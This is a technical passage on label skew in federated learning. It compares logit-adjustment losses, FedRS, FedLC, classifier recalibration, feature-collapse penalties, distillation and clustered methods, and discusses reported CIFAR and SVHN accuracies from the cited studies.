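During training, the loss adds log π(y) to each class's logit, so the logits have to represent only log p(x | y). At prediction time, the model uses the logits without adding this term. *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2020) calls its version Balanced Softmax, and *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) treats Balanced Softmax and this loss as the same.

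For simple models such as linear ones, Menon and colleagues expect no difference between correcting during training and correcting afterwards, but neural networks may reach different solutions. In federated learning the choice also matters because a correction after training leaves the weights that clients send to the server unchanged, whereas a corrected loss changes what the server averages. The corrected loss also aligns the clients' objectives. A client with a 95/5 prior and one with a 5/95 prior would ordinarily train towards thresholds of 1.47 and −1.47, but with the corrected loss both train towards 0.

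#### Weighting and rescaling

A more familiar remedy is to multiply the loss on each example by 1/π(y), so that rare classes count for more. With unlimited data this also leads to the best balanced classifier. But a large network can often fit every training example. As Menon and colleagues point out, a model with zero training loss still has zero loss after any reweighting, so the weights have little effect. The logit correction requires a larger margin when a rare class competes with a common one. With a 95/5 prior, the rare class's logit must exceed the common class's by an extra log 19 ≈ 2.94 to reach the same loss as without the correction.

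Another approach divides each class's weights by their length, on the assumption that common classes end up with longer weight vectors. Menon and colleagues tested that assumption on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. It held when they trained with momentum. With Adam, another widely used training algorithm, the lengths were unrelated to class frequency or even greater for rarer classes, although the balanced errors were similar. Dividing also cannot raise a rare class's negative logit above another class's positive one, since the signs stay the same.

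#### When the subtraction is exact

Subtracting log π(y) is an exact correction only if the model's probabilities match the true ones for its training distribution. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls this the calibration assumption. Neural networks are often overconfident, which violates this assumption, so Menon and colleagues treat τ as a setting to tune. In the Gaussian example, τ = 0.5 would move the threshold only halfway, to 0.74, and give a balanced accuracy of 78%.

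The correction also assumes that p(x | y) is the same in training and testing, but *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* argues that a rare class has too few examples to represent the variety in the test data. If a hospital has five scans of a tumour, the model learns what those five look like. Subtracting the prior makes the model predict "tumour" more often, but doesn't help it recognise tumours that look different.

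### Why a missing class defeats the correction

When π(y) = 0, log π(y) is minus infinity. Subtracting it after training would give the missing class an infinite logit, and the model would predict that class for every input. If several classes are missing, their logits all tie.

A client's data contain no information about a class that is missing from them. Dividing p(y | x) by π(y) recovers p(x | y) as long as both are above zero, but for a missing class the result is 0/0. Suppose the client in the Gaussian example has class A only. Its data would look the same whether class B were centred at +1, +10 or −5, so no formula applied to those data can find the right threshold.

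Replacing a missing class's zero count with a small number avoids an infinite correction but makes the size of the correction arbitrary. If a client has 500 examples and counts each missing class as if it had one example, the correction adds log 500 ≈ 6.2 to that class's logit. Training keeps lowering the logit, so a correction that is too large after one pass over the data may be too small after ten.

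When the training loss scales each class's term in the softmax sum by its frequency in the client's data, a frequency of zero causes no numerical problem. The missing class drops out of the sum, so the client returns that class's classifier weights unchanged, and any knowledge of the class has to come from other clients through the server. However, those weights were fitted to the shared model's features, which local training may change.

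A client with only one class learns nothing from this approach, because the sum has a single term, which makes the fraction always 1 and the loss always zero. Ordinary training does no better in that case, because the model soon predicts that class for every input.

### FedRS and FedLC

FedRS, short for federated learning with restricted softmax, deals only with missing classes. Li and colleagues describe it together with their later method. During local training, the client multiplies each missing class's logit by a factor s between 0 and 1 and leaves the other logits alone:

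p(c | x) = exp(s(c) · z(c)) / Σ exp(s(j) · z(j))

where s(c) = 1 for classes the client has and s(c) = s for missing ones. The push on a missing class's weights becomes

w(c) ← w(c) − s · η · Σ p(c | x) · h

With s = 1 this is ordinary softmax, and with s = 0 the weights stay fixed.

Intermediate values of s also change p(c | x), which can make the push stronger. With s = 0.5, a missing class's logit of −4 becomes −2, making exp(z) about 7.4 times as large. When the other classes dominate the sum, the push is then 3.7 times as strong as under ordinary softmax, even after multiplying by s. The push is weaker than under ordinary softmax only while the unscaled logit is above about −1.4. FedRS therefore mainly slows the first pushes, which were the strongest in Li and colleagues' measurements.

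The slower pushes under restricted softmax help the shared model but not necessarily the client's own. Li and colleagues' combined method, MAP, therefore splits each round of local training into two stages. The client trains with restricted softmax for half its passes and sends the result to the server, then continues with ordinary softmax to produce its own model.

FedLC corrects for rare classes as well. The FedLC paper starts from the log π(y) correction but then replaces it with a term based on the number of examples, n(c). The logit that enters the training loss is

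z(c) − τ · n(c)^(−1/4)

The term is larger for classes with fewer examples, so the model has to give these classes higher logits during training. The exponent of −1/4 comes from minimising a bound on the test error of classes with few examples, so its justification is scarce data rather than the prior. When n(c) = 0, the term is infinite and the class drops out of the loss, as it does with log π(y).

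The Gaussian example shows how different the corrections are. Suppose the 95/5 client has 475 examples of class A and 25 of class B, and that its model reaches the lowest possible loss:

| Training loss | Threshold | Own-distribution accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 1.47 | 96% | 66% |
| FedRS | 1.47 | 96% | 66% |
| FedLC, τ = 1 | 1.36 | 96% | 68% |
| FedLC, τ = 5 | 0.89 | 95% | 76% |
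| Logit adjustment, τ = 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

FedRS changes nothing because neither class is missing. FedLC with τ = 1 gives class B an advantage of only 0.23, compared with the 2.94 needed to cancel the prior. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the bias would be just as large, but the advantage would shrink to 0.13. A bigger τ helps, but the right value depends on how many examples the client has.

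### How much the corrections gain

Both methods improve the shared model in the papers that introduced them. To test FedRS, Li and colleagues gave clients incomplete sets of classes, had 20% of the clients take part in each of 150 rounds and measured the shared model's accuracy on balanced data. FedRS beat FedAvg with all eight combinations of dataset and network. The gains ranged from 0.6 percentage points, with one network on CIFAR-100, to 5.9 on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was 64.0% with FedAvg and 66.6% with FedRS. Scaffold, which corrects the direction of each client's updates without using labels, also averaged 66.6%.

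The FedLC paper reports larger gains in experiments with 20 clients, 400 rounds and five repetitions. With two CIFAR-10 classes per client, FedAvg reached 52.2% accuracy, FedRS 55.9% and FedLC 61.9%. Under a Dirichlet split with α = 0.05, FedAvg reached 37.6% and FedLC 54.6%. In a separate test, clients started from the same model and trained for one pass over their local data. Their models had higher average accuracy on every class with FedLC than with FedAvg.

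Diao, Li and He (2023), in *Exploiting Label Skews in Federated Learning with Model Concatenation*, tested both methods as rivals to their own, which joins the features of several group models. They used s = 0.5 for FedRS, as its authors recommend, and chose the best of three values of τ for FedLC. These are the shared models' accuracies on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client:

| Clients | Taking part in each round | FedAvg | FedRS | FedLC |
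|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | all | 53.6% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| 40 | half | 49.2% | 57.0% | 49.1% |
| 100 | half | 44.4% | 54.4% | 52.6% |
| 200 | half | 39.7% | 46.2% | 48.6% |

With 40 clients that all take part, FedRS does barely better than FedAvg, and FedLC does nearly four points worse. With 100 clients, half of them in each round, FedRS beats FedAvg by ten points and FedLC beats it by eight. FedLC overtakes FedRS only with 200 clients. The results for 40 clients are averages over three runs, and in the second row the standard deviations for FedAvg and FedLC are 3.5 and 4.1 points. Diao and colleagues don't report standard deviations for 100 and 200 clients, so the order of FedRS and FedLC there could be due to chance.

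#### Partial participation

The second row differs only in client participation and in having twice as many rounds, which keeps the total communication the same. FedAvg drops by more than four points and FedRS gains about three.

The Gaussian example suggests why. If one client has a 95/5 prior and another has 5/95, their classifiers score class B at 2x − 2.94 and 2x + 2.94. The opposite biases cancel when averaged, giving 2x with a threshold of 0, so no correction is needed. But if a round includes three clients of the first kind and one of the second, the averaged threshold is 0.74 and balanced accuracy falls to 78%. Correcting each client's loss would keep the threshold at 0 regardless of which clients took part.

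If each of 40 clients holds two of ten classes, each class has eight holders on average. When half of the clients take part in a round, a class with eight holders has four of them in the round on average, but in nearly a quarter of rounds it has at most two or at least six. Participating clients that don't hold the class push its logit down, so its score in the shared model depends partly on which clients take part. *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also links FedAvg's unstable performance to class imbalance in the classifier, and proposes a softmax corrected by the label prior.

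When every client takes part, a correction can do harm, because the pushes that lower a class's score on images of other classes carry information. An image of a cat is evidence about what a truck does not look like. If each client took one small step, the average of their updates, weighted by the amount of data, would equal a step on the pooled data, with pulls and pushes in the right proportion, and shrinking the pushes would distort that step. The pushes cause trouble when clients take many steps between averages and the pushes build up with no pull to balance them.

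#### Amount of local training

With 40 clients, FedLC scores about the same whether all or half of them take part in each round, so client sampling does not explain its results. It overtakes FedAvg when the number of clients rises from 40 to 100, which cuts each client's share of the 50,000 training images from 1,250 to 500. Because clients make ten passes over their data in batches of 64, their training steps per round fall from about 200 to about 80.

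FedLC may work better when clients train less between averages. In the FedLC paper's test on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, its lead over FedAvg was 16 points with one local pass per round, 3 points with five, and less than 2 points with ten or twenty. By contrast, the paper reports a fairly steady lead of 13 to 15 points as the number of clients rose from 10 to 100.

#### Other splits and datasets

In Diao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, FedLC and FedRS gained much over FedAvg only when the labels were strongly skewed. With 100 clients and a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5, FedAvg and FedLC both scored 58.1% and FedRS scored 59.0%. At α = 0.1, the more skewed split, FedAvg scored 45.0%, FedLC 50.0% and FedRS 50.5%.

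On easier images, the corrections often reduced accuracy. With 40 clients, all taking part and each holding two classes, FedAvg reached 82.8% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, while FedRS reached 79.5% and FedLC 75.7%. With a larger network, FedAvg scored 82.5%, while FedRS fell to 75.5% and FedLC to 67.1%. Partial participation did not reliably reverse this result. With 100 clients, half taking part in each round, both corrections beat FedAvg on SVHN by more than five points, but with 200 clients FedRS matched FedAvg and FedLC was almost three points behind.

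The sampling explanation fits the CIFAR-100 results less well. Diao and colleagues used 200 clients with two classes each, and 20% of clients took part in each round. About 40% of the classes then have no holder in a given round, so protecting missing classes should matter a lot. Yet FedRS scored 7.0% and FedLC 3.8%, both below FedAvg's 8.4%. A likely reason is that each client lacks 98 of the 100 classes. If missing classes drop out of the loss, the client learns to tell its two classes apart but gets no signal to separate them from the other 98. The pushes are then almost the only thing that connects one client's classes with another's.

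All these scores are for shared models, which clients with other classes helped train. A client's own model depends much more on its own data, and FedLC barely improved the client models in Ye and colleagues' test.

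## Whether the learned features are damaged too

Logit corrections and similar losses adjust the classifier, so they can only help if the features already distinguish the classes. If the extractor gives cats and dogs the same features, no final layer can separate them. When the features do differ and only the final layer is biased, freezing the extractor and retraining that layer on balanced data can correct the bias with little compute.

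Low accuracy does not show whether the learned features or the classifier is at fault. *Benchmarking Federated Learning and Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification* (2026) reports that FedAvg reached 58.5% accuracy in classifying three-dimensional shapes across five clients with skewed labels, compared with 92.3% for training on pooled data. The paper suggests that the early layers adapted to the shapes common at each client, but a biased classifier could also have lowered the score.

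### Where client models differ most

An early layer-by-layer comparison comes from Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *No Fear of Heterogeneity*. They trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients at α = 0.1, then gave the same images to pairs of client models. For each layer, they measured how similar the two models' outputs were, using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

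X and Y hold the two models' outputs, with one row per image and the mean of each column subtracted. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same way, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other, and 0 if the outputs are uncorrelated.

CKA similarity fell with depth and was lowest in the classifier. Luo and colleagues concluded that the classifier is the main reason for poor accuracy on non-IID data. However, every other layer was also less similar than in models trained on IID data. CKA also doesn't measure how useful the features are. Two extractors can produce different features that both separate all ten classes, or similar features that both fail on the rare ones.

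### Retraining only the classifier

For a more direct test, Luo and colleagues froze the extractor of a finished FedAvg model and retrained its classifier on all the training images. Real clients cannot pool their images or features like this, so the authors also developed Classifier Calibration with Virtual Representations (CCVR), which uses synthetic features:

1. The server sends the finished extractor to the clients.
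2. For each class it has, a client computes the features of its images and sends the server their mean and covariance. The covariance records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. The server combines these into one mean and one covariance per class. The combined mean is the average of the clients' means, weighted by their numbers of examples. The combined covariance also takes in the differences between the clients' means.
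4. The server draws synthetic features for each class from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance, and retrains the classifier on them.

Drawing the same number of synthetic features for every class gives the classifier a balanced training set, even if every client's data are skewed. But each class must appear in at least one client's data, because clients cannot use their own data to produce synthetic features for a class that none of them has.

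Sending average features protects a client's privacy less when the client has few examples of a class, because the mean of a single example is just that example's features. Luo and colleagues could reconstruct a recognisable picture from one image's features, but not from the mean of three images' features.

These are the shared models' accuracies:

| Dataset | FedAvg | With CCVR | Classifier retrained on all real images |
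|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 68.6% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 58.6% | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.05 | 52.3% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 | 66.3% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| CINIC-10, α = 0.5 | 60.2% | 70.0% | 73.5% |

CCVR achieves between half and three quarters of the gain from retraining on real images. The gain is largest on CINIC-10. On CIFAR-100 there is almost nothing to gain, which "No Fear of Heterogeneity" attributes to features that separate the 100 classes poorly.

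The CIFAR-10 rows also suggest that skew damages the features. When α falls from 0.5 to 0.05, FedAvg's accuracy drops by 16.3 points. It still drops by 15.0 points when the classifier is retrained on all the real images, so retraining recovers only 1.3 points of the extra loss from stronger skew. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that calibration alone cannot match the accuracy of IID training when the data are highly skewed, and that good features matter more.

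#### A newer test with a different answer

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) describes a similar experiment, also on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. The authors trained a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the frozen features of all the training images. In a separate test, they retrained the existing classifier on only 200 images, 20 per class. The main experiments removed 99.9% of the network's weights during local training, which makes the network easier to analyse. A control experiment kept all the weights.

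| Network and data | Shared model | New classifier, all images | Retrained classifier, 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned, IID | 68.3% | 68.5% | 65.9% |
| Pruned, α = 0.05 | 43.1% | 64.7% | 53.3% |
| Unpruned, IID | 74.2% | 74.2% | 62.7% |
| Unpruned, α = 0.05 | 49.9% | 65.8% | 60.7% |

In the unpruned network, skew lowers the shared model's score by 24.3 points but the new classifier's by only 8.4. By this measure, worse features account for about a third of the shared model's drop, but only 15% in the pruned network.

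Retraining on 200 images also helps the skewed models, but it lowers the unpruned IID model's accuracy by 11.5 points. The classifier in this network takes 4,096 features as input, and 200 images are too few to fit it well. The scores in the last column therefore reflect the shortage of images as well as the quality of the features.

The paper's other evidence is weaker. At α = 0.05, the pruned shared model recognised no cats or deer, yet the paper reports a small sub-network for each of these classes that scored 100% on it. Each score counts only images of that class, so a sub-network that labelled every image "cat" would also score 100% for cats.

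The two studies differ sharply in how much a new classifier recovers, likely because the classifier begins at a different point in each network. In Luo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, four fully connected layers come between the convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, and the classifier. Retraining only the classifier leaves those four layers frozen, and the CKA results suggest that late layers differ most between clients. In the newer study's network, the classifier takes the convolutional layers' output directly, so a new classifier replaces everything after them. If skew mainly harms the last few layers, most of the damage would appear as bad features in the first study and as a bad classifier in the second.

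The number of features alone does not explain the disagreement. The newer study also tested a small ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) whose classifier takes 256 features as input, as many as in Luo and colleagues' network. At α = 0.05, a new classifier raised its accuracy from 34.2% to 49.4%, only 4.6 points below the 54.0% reached with a new classifier on IID features.

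### Dimensional collapse

Features can get worse by becoming redundant. An extractor may output 512 numbers for each image, but if many of them rise and fall together, the images differ in far fewer than 512 independent ways. This effect is called dimensional collapse, and *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Dimensional Collapse in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2022) first described it in federated learning.

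They measured it with the covariance matrix of the features:

Σ = (1/N) · Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

where hᵢ is the feature vector of test image i, h̄ is the average over all N images, and the sum runs over the images. The singular values of this matrix are the variances of the features along its main directions. With two features that are always equal, every image lies on one line, so one singular value is positive and the other is zero.

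Shi and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a compact image network, on CIFAR-100 with ten clients. With IID data, almost all of the 100 largest singular values were well above zero. The number well above zero shrank as α fell to 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01. Shi and colleagues concluded that the shared model inherits this collapse from the clients' own models, which showed the same trend.

They explain it with a simplified network that has only linear layers. Training changes the extractor's weights through the matrix

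G = Σ π(c) · (e(c) − p̄(c)) · x̄(c)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the classes. Here e(c) is the correct output for class c (1 for that class and 0 for the others), p̄(c) is the model's average prediction on the client's examples of the class, and x̄(c) is the average input. Each class adds a matrix of rank one, which acts along a single direction, and its weight is the class's share of the data. If a client has only two classes, G has rank two at most, so training strengthens only a few directions in the extractor.

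Nine dimensions are enough to separate ten classes perfectly, so having fewer directions is not always a problem. Collapse does harm if the lost directions would have distinguished classes that the client rarely or never sees. Singular values cannot show whether that has happened, because they are computed without the labels.

#### The FedDecorr penalty

Shi and colleagues' remedy, FedDecorr, discourages redundant features during local training. The client rescales each of its d features to have mean 0 and variance 1, computes the matrix K of correlations between them, and minimises

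loss = cross-entropy + β · ‖K‖² / d²

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the authors recommend 0.1. The penalty is 1/d if no two features are correlated and 1 if all are perfectly correlated. The authors prove that ‖K‖² − d equals the sum of (λᵢ − 1)² over K's singular values λᵢ, whose average is always 1. Lowering the penalty therefore makes the singular values more equal, without having to calculate them. With the penalty, a round on CIFAR-10 took 6.9 minutes instead of 6.7.

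With ten clients and α = 0.05, FedDecorr raised FedAvg's accuracy from 64.9% to 73.1% on CIFAR-10, from 59.9% to 61.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 35.0% to 40.3% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With 100 clients, the gain on TinyImageNet was nine points. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 5.0 points for a network with 512 features and 1.5 points for one with 64, which is consistent with wider networks having more feature directions to lose.

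Other results fit the explanation less well. On TinyImageNet, FedDecorr gained around two points even with IID data, so part of its benefit there is unrelated to label skew. On CIFAR-10, it gained 7.0 points with three classes per client but only 2.0 with two, even though the explanation predicts a stronger collapse with two. All these scores come from the model's own classifier, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from better features.

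### Forgetting during local training

The shared model that a client receives already knows something about the classes the client lacks. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning*, compared the loss of this knowledge to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns several tasks in sequence gets worse at the earlier ones. They measured forgetting in the shared model as

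F = (1/C) · Σ max (A(c, t) − A(c, T))

where A(c, t) is the accuracy on class c after round t, T is the last round, and the maximum is over all earlier rounds. If a class reached 80% at its best and ended at 30%, it contributes 0.5 to the sum. With 100 clients on CIFAR-10, ten of them in each round, FedAvg's F was 0.28 at α = 0.5 and 0.71 at α = 0.05.

Models were tested on two class mixtures to see where the forgetting happens. The first matched the client's own class shares, π(c), and the second gave each class a share of (1 − π(c)) / (C − 1), which favours the classes the client lacks. For a client with 90% of its data in one of ten classes and 10% in another, the second mixture has 1.1% of the first class, 10% of the second and 11.1% of each missing class. As in the *FedBABU* experiments, local training helped on the first mixture and hurt on the second, but here averaging did not fully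 undo the loss.

#### Distilling only the wrong classes

Lee and colleagues' method, FedNTD, makes the client's model imitate part of the shared model's predictions during local training. For each image, the client takes both models' logits, leaves out the correct class and applies softmax to the rest. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty for the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Because the penalty leaves out the correct class, it never conflicts with the label. Suppose a client has a picture of a cat, and the shared model gives the other classes logits of 2 for dog, 1 for deer and −2 for truck. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. Cross-entropy pushes up the client model's logit for cat, while the penalty keeps dog ahead of deer and deer ahead of truck, even if the client has no pictures of deer or trucks.

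The penalty depends only on the differences between the wrong classes' logits, so it does not stop them all from falling together. A client that has only cat pictures can still learn to answer "cat" every time. If the client has both cats and dogs, cat is a wrong class in every dog picture, so the penalty limits how far the missing classes' logits can fall below the cat logit.

With at most two CIFAR-10 classes per client, FedNTD raised accuracy from 40.1% to 52.6% and lowered F from 0.59 to 0.43. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 40.2% at α = 0.05 and from 62.5% to 66.1% at α = 0.5. Scaffold matched FedNTD at α = 0.5, but its accuracy fell to 10% at α = 0.05.

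#### Forgotten predictions and lost features

F describes the model's predictions, which can swing from round to round if the classifier is biased and different clients take part. Lee and colleagues also recorded which class activated each neuron most strongly on average, then counted how many neurons kept the same class from one round's shared model to the next. In a late layer of 128 neurons, 90% kept their class under FedAvg with IID data, but only 61% did with at most two classes per client. FedNTD raised that 61% to 84%.

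So the features change too, but a neuron that switches to another class may still help to identify the first one. The pruned network recognised no cats or deer, but a new classifier on its features reached 64.7% over all ten classes. If the new classifier had also missed every cat and deer, it would have needed 81% on the other eight classes to reach that score. It probably recognised some of both, which means that the pruned network's features still contained information that its original classifier did not use.

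### Larger and pretrained networks

*The Other Side of the Coin* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied what averaging does to larger networks, including ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Each client had images in a different style, such as photographs or sketches, so the experiments tested feature shift, not label skew. After averaging, features of the same class were more scattered and different classes were closer together. This damage grew from layer to layer, and the final features also fitted the classifier less well. Both problems were smaller when training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

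New linear classifiers trained on frozen features worked much better on other clients' images when the features came from the averaged model than when they came from a single client's model. A client's feature extractor can therefore become too specialised even if the shared one remains useful.

Pretraining gives clients good features from the start. *OvA-LP* (2025) finds that, on CIFAR-10, the features of a pretrained ViT-L/16 form tighter and better-separated classes than those of a randomly initialised one. It argues that this limits the bias that local training can introduce.

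However, good features do not remove the classifier's bias. In *Calibrating Biased Distribution in VFM-derived Latent Space via Cross-Domain Geometric Consistency* (2025), clients train a small classifier on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Correcting the skewed feature distributions still raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, especially under severe label skew.

Local training can also damage features that were good at the start. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), clients adapted a shared model to their own data, and the models whose features changed more also lost more accuracy on other clients' data. Training the classifier first and then the whole network reduced both the feature change and the accuracy drop. The experiments involved feature shift, and the paper's theory also covers concept shift, but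 neither isolates label skew.

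## Why grouping similar clients keeps the skew

Clustered federated learning changes which clients' models the server averages together, but not the loss or the network. If all the clients in a group have many cats and few trucks, the group model trains on the same skew, so its classifier and features suffer much as a single client's would. Many grouping rules produce such groups even if their designers never look at the labels.

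### How grouping rules pick up class shares

In IFCA, each client takes the group model with the lowest loss on its own data. If group model k has an average loss of ℓₖ(c) on class c, its loss on client i's data is

Lᵢ(k) = Σ πᵢ(c) · ℓₖ(c)

with the sum running over the classes. Under pure label skew, ℓₖ(c) is the same for every client apart from sampling noise, so clients can choose different models only because their class shares differ.

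Suppose model 1 has an average loss of 0.5 on cats and 2.0 on trucks, and model 2 has the reverse. A client with 80% cats and 20% trucks has a loss of 0.8 under model 1 and 1.7 under model 2, so it picks model 1. A client with 80% trucks picks model 2. Each model then trains mostly on the class it already handles better, which widens the difference in the next round.

Class shares also affect rules that group clients by comparing their updates. Averaged over a client's data, the derivative of the loss with respect to class c's logit is the model's average probability for that class minus the class's share of the data, π(c). Early in training, the probabilities for all C classes are close to 1/C, so the client's data push each logit up or down roughly in proportion to π(c) − 1/C. If two clients each have two equally common classes out of ten, the cosine similarity between their pushes is 1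 when they have the same classes, 0.38 when they share one and −0.25 when they share none.

Sattler and colleagues' CFL separates clients only after the shared model stops improving. In their digit example, the updates of clients with different classes had shrunk towards zero by then. Updates are less likely to shrink this way when classes overlap. In the Gaussian example, the shared model's threshold of 0 suits neither the 95/5 client nor the 5/95 client, so their updates keep pointing in opposite directions, which leads CFL to separate them.

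Other methods deliberately group clients by the classes in their data. *Clust-PSI-PFL* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Elbamby and colleagues, 2025) groups clients by their label counts before training starts. *FMCL* (2026) also groups clients once at the start, using class-aware representations from a large pretrained model, then trains each group separately.

In some benchmarks, the grouping counted as correct separates clients by class. In two of the data splits that Zuziak and colleagues use, the intended groups share no classes. If K groups divide all the classes this way, each model can recognise only its own group's classes, so the models' maximum balanced accuracy averages 1/K, or 33% for three groups.

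### What averaging within a group leaves behind

A group's label prior is the average of its members' priors, weighted by their amounts of data. Averaging can cancel the members' biases only where they differ. The table shows this for four clients with equal amounts of data from the Gaussian example, two with a 95/5 prior and two with a 5/95 prior:

| Grouping | Group priors | Own-distribution accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
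|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 50/50 | 84% | 84% |
| Two groups of similar clients | 95/5 and 5/95 | 96% | 66% |
| Two groups with one client of each kind | both 50/50 | 84% | 84% |

The usual training objective does little to prevent this drop in balanced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues define it as the sum of the clients' expected losses, typically weighted by each client's share of the data, so a group model can perform poorly on its rare classes with little increase in the objective.

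Each group model also trains on less data than one shared model would. Ben Ali and colleagues tested this with clients that had balanced labels but different amounts of data. They divided the clients into four groups by how much data they had, and trained one model centrally on each group's pooled data. These models averaged 92.1% on MNIST, compared with 95.7% for a single FedAvg model. They averaged 85.7% against 89.1% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and 87.4% against 93.4% on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Training time may explain part of the difference, because the group models were trained for 50 passes over their data and FedAvg's clients for 200.

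Grouping can become less accurate when some groups have more data than others. Ben Ali, Peninou and Megdiche (2025), in *A Robust Clustered Federated Learning Approach for Non-IID Data with Quantity Skew*, tested four groups whose clients had 5, 20, 100 or 200 images per class. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for random grouping, to measure how well each method recovered the true groups. The index for a method that groups clients by their model weights fell from 0.68 with equal amounts of data to 0.38 with unequal amounts. They note that the initial shared model is biased towards the group with the most data.

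### Three kinds of shift at once

In *FedRC*, Guo, Tang and Lin examined what existing methods group by when clients differ in several ways. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and combined three shifts:

- **Label skew:** a Dirichlet draw with α = 1.0 set the class shares.
- **Feature shift:** each client's images had one of 20 styles, made by corrupting the pictures.
- **Concept shift:** each client used one of three label maps, so the same picture could have three different correct labels.

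The skew was probably stronger than α = 1.0 suggests. Guo and colleagues cite Hsu and colleagues' recipe, in which α = 1 corresponds to 0.1 in the first section's table. In a related test, clients that trained models alone reached 86.6% accuracy on their own CIFAR-100 data. That would be surprising unless each client had only a few of the 100 classes.

They ran four clustered methods (IFCA, FeSEM, FedEM and FedSoft) to convergence and recorded which classes, styles and label maps ended up in each group. FeSEM alternates between assigning clients to groups and updating the group models. FedEM gives each client a weighted mixture of all the group models' predictions. FedSoft also lets a client belong partly to several groups, and it trains a personal model for each client alongside the group models.

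None of the four methods separated data with different label maps, the only difference that makes separate models necessary. Label skew strongly influenced IFCA, FeSEM and FedEM, which tended to put data with the same class labels in the same group. IFCA and FeSEM also grouped data by image style, while FedSoft's groups followed no clear pattern.

Guo and colleagues used 300 clients and three groups for their main accuracy tests. "Local" accuracy is the average over these clients' own test data. "Global" accuracy is the average over three extra clients, one for each label map, with balanced labels.

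| Method | CIFAR-10, local | CIFAR-10, global | Tiny-ImageNet, local | Tiny-ImageNet, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 30.3% | 30.5% | 18.6% | 14.3% |
| IFCA | 43.8% | 26.6% | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| FeSEM | 45.3% | 30.8% | 23.1% | 12.0% |
| FedEM | 51.3% | 43.4% | 28.6% | 17.3% |
| CFL, any number of groups | 67.1% | 26.2% | 23.6% | 12.5% |
| FedSoft | 83.1% | 22.0% | 70.8% | 2.7% |
| FedRC | 62.7% | 63.8% | 34.5% | 27.8% |

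Most of the clustered methods beat FedAvg on local data but match it or do worse on global data. The table seems to show that each group's model reflects its clients' class proportions, but label skew cannot explain the whole gap.

The label maps alone keep the global scores low. One map leaves CIFAR-10's labels 0 to 9 unchanged, another changes label y to 9 − y, and the third changes y to y + 1, with 9 becoming 0. A model that predicts the unchanged labels perfectly is wrong on every image under the other two maps, so it averages 33%. The two altered maps agree on two of the ten classes, so the best possible single model can reach 40%. IFCA and FeSEM mixed the maps within their groups, so their group models had much the same limit as FedAvg's shared model.

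The label maps also create a gap between local and global accuracy, even without label skew. Half of the 300 clients kept the original labels and a quarter used each of the other two maps, but the three global test clients were weighted equally. A perfect model for the original labels would therefore score 50% locally and 33% globally.

FedSoft's two scores may not come from the same models. When a personalised method has no global model, Guo and colleagues average its clients' models and test the result. If they did this for FedSoft, the 83.1% comes from testing the personal models, and the 22.0% comes from testing an average of models trained on conflicting labels.

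### Isolating the label skew

The paper also has CIFAR-10 experiments without conflicting labels. In one, all 300 clients used the same label map but still had label skew and feature shift. In another, 100 clients had label skew only.

| Method | Label and feature shift, local | Label and feature shift, global | Label skew only, local | Label skew only, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 53.6% | 61.9% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
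| IFCA | not reported | not reported | 36.7% | 14.8% |
| FeSEM | 53.3% | 48.0% | 50.5% | 26.8% |
| FedEM | 64.4% | 58.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| FedRC | 58.8% | 64.2% | 70.7% | 70.6% |

With both label and feature shift, FedAvg scores higher on the balanced global test set than on local data, probably because the global test images have no corruptions. FeSEM, which groups similar clients, matches FedAvg on local data but scores 14 points lower on the balanced set. Conflicting labels cannot explain this gap, so the result supports the argument that grouping preserves the skew.

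With label skew only, IFCA scores 51 points below FedAvg on balanced data and 29 points below it on local data. FeSEM scores 39 and 15 points below FedAvg, respectively. A group model that had only adapted to its clients' class shares should do well on those clients' data, so something else must have gone wrong. Smaller training sets and changes in group membership between rounds are possible reasons.

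The scores may also be unstable. In the experiment with all three shifts, Guo and colleagues varied the share of clients that took part in each round. IFCA's global accuracy was 16.7% with 20% of clients, 49.5% with 80% and 26.6% with all of them. They give no standard deviations for these side experiments.

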